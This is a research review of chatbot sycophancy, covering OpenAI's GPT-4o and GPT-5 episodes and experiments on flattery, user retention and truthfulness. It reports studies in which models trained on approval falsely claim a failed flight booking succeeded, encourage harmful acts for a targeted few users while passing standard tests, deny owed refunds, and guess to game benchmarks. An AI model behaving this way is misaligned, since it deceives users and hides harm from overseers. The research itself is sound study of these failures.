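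The evidence is clearer for the next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model on 7 August, explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

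The live figures are more persuasive because they come from ordinary conversations, but OpenAI did not say how common sycophancy had been to begin with. Another risk is that a model trained against a score can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, worries that this will eventually make sycophancy subtler and therefore more dangerous, though he accepts that removing the crude kind was a large improvement.

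### "Code Orange"

Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but after protests Altman announced within days that paying users could keep it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

People had complaints about GPT-5 besides the loss of flattery. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that users also found it less helpful with simple tasks and too cautious. OpenAI had changed much more than the amount of flattery, so the reaction doesn't show how popular a warm but honest GPT-5 would have been.

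In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", the middle level of OpenAI's internal urgency scale. According to four employees who saw the message, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more like a friend again. A November update made the model warmer.

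Altman then raised the alert to "code red" on 1 December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff to delay work on advertising and agents and to improve ChatGPT. His memo referred to user signals like those that had made GPT-4o popular, according to the *Journal* passages that ziyunli quotes. ChatGPT still missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

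The Code Orange memo is good evidence that OpenAI set a growth target in response to a model that users found less appealing. It does not show how the company pursued that target. Faster answers, fewer needless refusals or a friendlier tone could increase daily users without flattery.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries had already written of hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because free users could not choose it. Some admirers tried to build their own copies using the access OpenAI still sold to developers.

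### Sycophancy in the 2026 models

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone several times in 2026. According to its release notes, it made the default personality more conversational in January and the tone more "measured and grounded" in February. In March, it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. The entries for these updates don't include sycophancy scores.

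OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the default models it released in August, also gives outsiders no way to compare those models with GPT-5 on sycophancy. The card reports results from tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, the last of which OpenAI introduced in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025. These tests measure something different from sycophancy, since a chatbot can call a bad café plan brilliant without encouraging the owner to rely on it emotionally. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, as it promised to.

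The August release also tested the promises OpenAI made in 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that live experiments had not shown an increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

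As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead after a live test gave better results than another check, in this case a set of simulations. But this time it checked the live test for harmful replies, whereas in 2025 it had relied on signs that users liked the model. It also published the unfavourable simulation results. The simulations were deliberately difficult and left out some of the safeguards around the model. Even so, a live test may include few conversations of this kind, so its better results are less reassuring than they sound.

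Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported in September 2026 that some users thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. The journalist's own five informal tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the matter. In November, a Russian technology site described a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). Almost half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown. The finding is about language models in general, so it does not show whether ChatGPT has improved since GPT-5.

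### A measurement error or a growth target?

OpenAI presents the April update as a measurement error that it corrected quickly. Much of the evidence supports this. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, withdrew the update within days, and then trained GPT-5 to flatter less. A company that wanted flattery to drive growth would have had little reason to do that.

The *Times* investigation suggests a less comfortable explanation, that OpenAI noticed the problem but gave more weight to how much people used the model. The two sources largely agree that staff responsible for judging the model's behaviour had doubts, and that favourable results from users outweighed them. The missing test made the doubts easier to override, because they remained a matter of opinion while the A/B results were numerical. The failure was therefore a measurement error, though some of OpenAI's staff had partly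 caught it.

It is less certain that growth was the reason. Four unnamed employees said HH brought people back more often, but they gave no figures, and nobody has reported how much this counted in the decision. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and its accounts refer only to "positive signals" from users. The A/B result doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, because HH also had better memory and other improvements.

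Later events are stronger evidence that growth affected OpenAI's priorities, though the company also had other reasons for its choices. It kept GG for its technical abilities, and the complaints about GPT-5 were partly about usefulness. OpenAI also seems to have acted faster when the problem was more obvious. Public ridicule led it to withdraw HH within days, while the milder GG stayed in use for more than three months.

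Internal records could show how OpenAI weighed return visits against its testers' objections. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

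## Do people prefer, trust and return to systems that flatter them?

OpenAI's live test could not separate the appeal of flattery from that of the other changes to GPT-4o. Several teams have run experiments that isolate the effect of flattery better. The best-known paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), measured how often chatbots side with their users and how people respond when they do.

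### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages and counted how often the replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The first set held 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had answered. The human answers approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was 48% higher on average. The second set held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The third set held 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, and the models approved 47% of the time.

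The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Its charts plot differences from the human rate, so the figure seems to mean a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a rate 1.49 times as high. On the advice requests, a 48-point gap would mean the models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time.

These percentages exclude replies that took no clear stand. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies to the harmful statements were counted, so explicit approval made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. The forum figure has a different weakness. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the paper, the models had to answer with only a verdict, and random guessing would have cleared half the writers.

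A fairer test is to tell the same quarrel from both sides. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with 1,591 conflicts. In 25% of them, GPT-5.4-mini told each party that they were not at fault. This is more direct evidence that a model can favour whoever is telling the story, though it comes from only one model.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then registered their analysis plans and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. The researchers also varied the reply's tone in the first experiment, and told some participants in the second that a person had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real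 conflict from their past for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove.

Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the reply and its source. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

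| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
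| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who were flattered rated their likelihood of returning 0.61 points, or 13%, higher than the other group did. Flattery also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had met with approval, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had met with disapproval. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but flattery swayed them just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

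Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". The experiments support the claim about harm better than the claim about engagement, because they measured what people said they would do after one reply or one conversation, not what they went on to do.

### Flattery compared with what?

The comparison group in the live chat talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Some of them had presumably done little wrong and may have disliked being scolded unfairly, in which case the experiment overstates the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

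Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from the first model's replies. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So people still preferred flattery in a fairer comparison, although nearly half chose another chatbot.

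Commercial chatbots already flatter users to some extent, so the more practical question is whether a company would gain by adding flattery to an ordinary product or lose by removing it. Naveed and Fain compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three modified versions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction, on a five-point scale, and 0.52 points lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Sycophancy also did not lengthen the conversations, which averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges in every group, though the experiment capped them at seven.

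In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra flattery slightly reduced demand. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before some of the decisions, they talked for a few minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT or to a more sycophantic version. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% of the sycophantic one's.

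Participants found the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. This last measure is better than a stated intention because the choice determined which chatbot a random 1% of participants got later. The underlying model had a larger effect. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

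These experiments suggest that a chatbot's appeal rises as it moves from disapproval or strict neutrality to the agreeableness of ordinary products, and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that market forces are not pushing towards more sycophancy. They also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. However, all of those models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the trend would also be flat if competition had already pushed companies to the level of flattery that users like best. Their experiment also can't show what a company would lose by offering a less sycophantic version, because they didn't test one.

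How people respond to flattery probably also depends on the type of conversation. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend was wrong, whereas someone dividing savings between a bank account and a fund wants the right answer and can use information from a chatbot even if it is slanted. In the tasks that had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot modestly improved participants' accuracy.

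### Warmth without agreement

A chatbot can disagree kindly, as in the tactful answer about the café's missing wages. If people mostly want kindness, a company can offer it without misleading anyone.

In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read replies that varied separately in tone and agreement. Agreement made people more convinced that they were right and more likely to return. A warm, informal tone did not make them more convinced, and it did not significantly change how likely they were to return. Agreement also raised trust in the reply's moral character, but less so when the tone was warm, perhaps because the combination seemed insincere.

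In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. Shifting its position towards the user's raised trust when the chatbot kept a neutral tone, but lowered trust and made it seem less authentic when it also paid compliments. A company that wanted to profit from agreement might therefore do better to drop the praise, which would also make the agreement harder to notice.

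Other evidence links people's intention to use a chatbot to its enthusiasm rather than its agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants read other people's conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots' uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Excitement correlated with a stronger intention to use the chatbot (0.29 and 0.32 in two samples), and fawning with a weaker one (−0.18 and −0.23). Uncritical agreement had no measurable link to intention. These results may not contradict the *Science* experiments, since a reader gains nothing when a chatbot agrees with someone else.

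Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment rated the accuracy-first chatbot 0.78 points lower for respect than the ordinary version, even though its instructions asked it to be respectful. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people minded that the chatbot disagreed or how it disagreed. If they minded how it disagreed, better training could remove much of the penalty for honesty, though training for warmth can itself make a model less accurate.

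### What happens over several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the gap widened during the trial. They also rated the conversations as more helpful throughout. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Flattery therefore kept its appeal for three weeks, at least in conversations about personal problems.

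About 84% of people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the groups. This is weak evidence of whether people would have kept returning without payment, because participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern from a four-week trial of chatbot warmth. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly it sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user, using five levels. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and shows interest in the user, but it does not necessarily agree with them.

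In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were more popular than strongly relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues argue that ratings from single conversations, which companies commonly use in training, overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

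But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who used these versions also ended the trial about 6 points more interested in AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern they saw in 23% of participants. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person developed this pattern. For a company that earns money from return visits, how much users want to come back may matter more than how much they like the product.

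Researchers can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and followed up about a year later. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share may be higher, since people who have lost interest in chatbots are probably less likely to answer a survey about them. A similar study could compare quitting rates across products if it also measured how much each one flattered its users.

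### When people notice the flattery

Some people lose trust in a chatbot when they can see that it is flattering them. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an early experiment with 100 participants, trust fell among those whose chatbot agreed with factual errors, and they relied on it only 58% of the time. When people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel, there is usually no factual error to reveal the flattery.

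Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust and the stated likelihood of returning, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. It did not reliably change how right participants thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends, and those who saw it still felt understood. A general warning about flattery seems to reduce its commercial appeal slightly but hardly changes its influence.

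Public opinion is divided too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in 9.5% of them and approval in 10.0%. Some approving users compared it to the support a therapist gives. Users rejected the exaggerated praise of the April 2025 update within days, but its milder replacement lasted for months. This suggests that flattery is most likely to be profitable when people don't notice it.

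### From a preference to a profit

A preference for flattery can affect products in two ways. The more direct way is through the ratings used in training, which can make a model more flattering even if flattery never earns the company anything. The experiments on personal conflicts are highly relevant here because, much like a thumbs-up button, they recorded people's judgement of a reply just after they had read it.

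The less direct route is through revenue, since people would have to like the flattery, come back because of it, and then keep paying or see more advertisements. Small effects would be enough to matter. If flattery raised the share of subscribers who renew each month from 90% to 91%, the average subscription would last 11.1 months instead of 10, and each subscriber would bring in 11% more. A researcher would need about 13,500 subscribers for each version of the product to have a good chance of detecting that one-point difference, far more than any of these experiments enrolled. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the test in a month.

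The laboratory ratings cannot replace that test. An extra 0.61 points on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular renewal rate. Most participants were paid volunteers using a free chatbot, with no rival product to switch to. Speed, price, accuracy and habit also affect whether people stay, and any of these could outweigh a modest preference for agreement. The bad advice might also have consequences, such as a lost friendship, though users may not blame the chatbot for them.

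Companies have published little of what they know. The link Meta reported between heart reactions and second-week activity is weak evidence about flattery, since people give hearts for many other reasons. OpenAI has not reported whether users returned as often to the less flattering GPT-5 as they had to GPT-4o.

The evidence is fairly strong that people who want advice about their own lives prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that is neutral or critical, and that this preference can last for three weeks. The evidence is much weaker for practical decisions, where more flattery than usual brought no benefit and may have put people off slightly. It is plausible that flattery keeps customers for months or makes them pay, but this is still a guess. The experiments give companies more reason to keep the agreeableness their products already have than to add more.

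## Does training for approval, sales or warmth make a model less truthful?

To test how commercial goals affect truthfulness, researchers train a copy of a model for approval, sales or warmth and compare its errors with the original's. Most published experiments find that the copy is less truthful, though often only slightly. Several of these experiments rely on simulated users.

### Competing for customers, votes and likes

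El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters, who each chose between two versions of the same text.

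El and Zou used these choices in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they kept the text that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. *Text feedback* did the same but also trained the model to predict each character's comments on the two texts. Unlike the choices alone, these comments can show which part of a pitch worked.

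Both methods usually made the texts more popular. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of theirs, but Qwen's pitches won only 50.5%. GPT-4o then checked texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. The table shows the percentage it flagged.

| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
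|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

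The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most rates started low, so the relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In the most striking case, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to 49. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large, but it could easily explain the rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches from about 9 to 15.

Llama's posts became more popular, and the number flagged for disinformation fell from about 80 to 57 with text feedback. The total for the two models together rose only slightly, from 97 to 106.

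"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked for numbers that were not in the source, so it flagged a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. A false claim without a number would not be flagged. The populism test checks for phrases such as "take back", which can appear in true posts.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more clear-cut than it was, because it pairs results from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from a different training method. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

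El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The loss of honesty therefore depends partly on how the researchers describe the audience.

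They also tested whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56.2%, close to its result with simulated customers. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25. The result supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to dishonesty, because they chose between two descriptions without trying the product.

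### Larger models and real listeners

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining, is the closest thing to a replication. It reports that training Qwen3-8B to get better deals made it less honest as both buyer and seller. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Nothing in the reward favoured deception, and the training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

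Only some newer models behave this way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as customer service agents. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers first checked that the model could correctly identify what the customer was owed, to distinguish lies from mistakes. They then gave it a business goal that favoured refusing the refund, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of business.

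When the researchers also used the test for training, rewards that favoured the company did not raise the rate of lying beyond noise. This counts against the idea that any commercial reward will make a model dishonest. The result may differ from El and Zou's because the falsehoods are of different kinds. A model that adds "soft and flexible silicone" to a description of a watch case is embellishing, whereas a model that denies a refund has to contradict a fact it has just stated correctly.

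Deception does not always win more business. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed for contracts by submitting bids, and most deceived without being told to. When researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5's bids became more deceptive, but agents allowed to deceive did not win more often.

The strongest evidence from real people concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, could change the minds of 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. They also assessed 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

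In one of these methods, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points with open models, but only about 0.6 points with commercial ones.

The most persuasive instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In a short chat, people can notice that an argument is full of facts more easily than they can check those facts. But the models were instructed to argue for one side, so the results apply more directly to sales and campaigning than to an assistant answering questions.

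### Training on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback closer to the ratings that chatbot companies collect. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation, rating and training. The users asked for help with personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions or political questions.

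The booking task shows how rewarding user satisfaction can teach a chatbot to lie. The chatbot tries to book a flight, but the booking software returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tend to rate the chatbot poorly if it admits the error and well if it claims success. After training, the chatbot often said it had booked the flight. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for them.

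Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problems experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and behaved badly only with them, even when the background did not describe them as gullible. Commercial chatbots with memory also have background information about their users, though nobody has shown that one has learned to single people out this way.

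Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were affected, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. A company that relied on such tests could overlook serious harm to a small group.

The researchers repeated the training on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and found similar problems. They did not try it on real users because of the cost and ethical risks. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, so the experiments show what a model can learn from bad feedback, but not how often real people give it.

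### Training for warmth

A company may train for warmth without using any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

The rewriting prompt appears in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Its instructions to GPT-4o were to preserve every fact, but also to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. This is probably more warmth than most companies would choose for a general assistant.

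The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Error rates had originally ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions.

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, which is worrying for chatbots that offer emotional support, since their users are more likely to be upset. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

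Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Most of the models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also caused errors, but less consistently.

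The cold version is a good control for the effects of retraining, but it differs from the warm one in more than friendliness. The warm rewrites included reassurance and validation, which are close to agreement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could learn to be friendly while still correcting people. Its training also included no reward for accuracy, which a commercial developer would normally add.

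### Why guessing pays

A model can lose truthfulness without trying to please anyone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common benchmarks reward models for guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

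"I don't know": 0

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose a model can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it can expect 60 points and 40 false answers. If it answers "I don't know" to those 50 questions, it gets 50 points and gives no false answers, but ranks lower.

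To remove this incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point. The guessing model's score falls to 60 − 40 = 20, while the candid one keeps its 50.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini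 would score −4.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Competition on such tests gives companies a reason to prefer models that guess. But most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming industry-wide scoring spreads responsibility beyond any one company. They also didn't measure how much benchmarks contribute to errors in actual products.

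Some false answers come from the initial training on text, before any company optimises the model for a ranking. If a fact such as an obscure person's birthday appears only once in that text, the model can't work it out from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

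### True statements that mislead

A chatbot that never says anything false can still leave people with false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot that can tell only the truth but chooses which truths to mention. The simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence and starts out undecided about, for example, whether vaccines are safe.

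In each round, the user expresses an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot then sees two relevant facts and mentions one. If vaccines are in fact safe, each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being worrying. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so it mentions a worrying fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic one looks for a fact that supports what the user has just said. If she expresses doubt about vaccines, it can find a worrying fact with probability

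1 − 0.6² = 64%

A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 after each worrying fact, and divides them by 1.5 after each reassuring one. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once the worrying facts outnumber the reassuring ones by 12. As she grows more worried, she expresses doubt more often, and so hears more worrying facts.

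Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When a fully sycophantic chatbot could invent evidence, about half the simulated users became 99% sure of a falsehood. A chatbot limited to true statements misled fewer users, but still more than an impartial one did, even when only one in ten of its replies was sycophantic.

Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but did not remove the effect. Among warned users, the truthful chatbot did more damage than the one that invented evidence, perhaps because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

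These simulations show that selection can mislead a rational person, but they do not estimate how often it happens, because the researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily and gave the user no other source of information. Someone who starts out fairly confident that vaccines are safe is less likely to be misled. Still, the result shows a weakness in tests that check an answer one claim at a time, since this chatbot would get a perfect score on them.

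### What the experiments leave out about commercial products

Researchers use small models because they are cheap to train, but the behaviour of these models may not carry over to the frontier models of late 2026. A more capable model might persuade with true claims where an 8-billion-parameter model makes things up, but it might also deceive more skilfully. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to answering this because they tested commercial models, though the newest of those dates from early 2025.

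Simulated audiences cannot punish a dishonest seller in many of the ways real customers can. The characters played by GPT-4o-mini never receive the product, so they cannot return it, complain or warn a friend. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. Simulated readers may also favour texts written in a style like their own, which would teach a model habits that people do not reward.

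The training is also simpler than a company's usual mix of reward signals. Meta's experiment with heart reactions was closer to commercial practice, but it did not measure truthfulness separately. No published experiment has tested how a frontier developer's training on real users' approval affects the accuracy of the released product.

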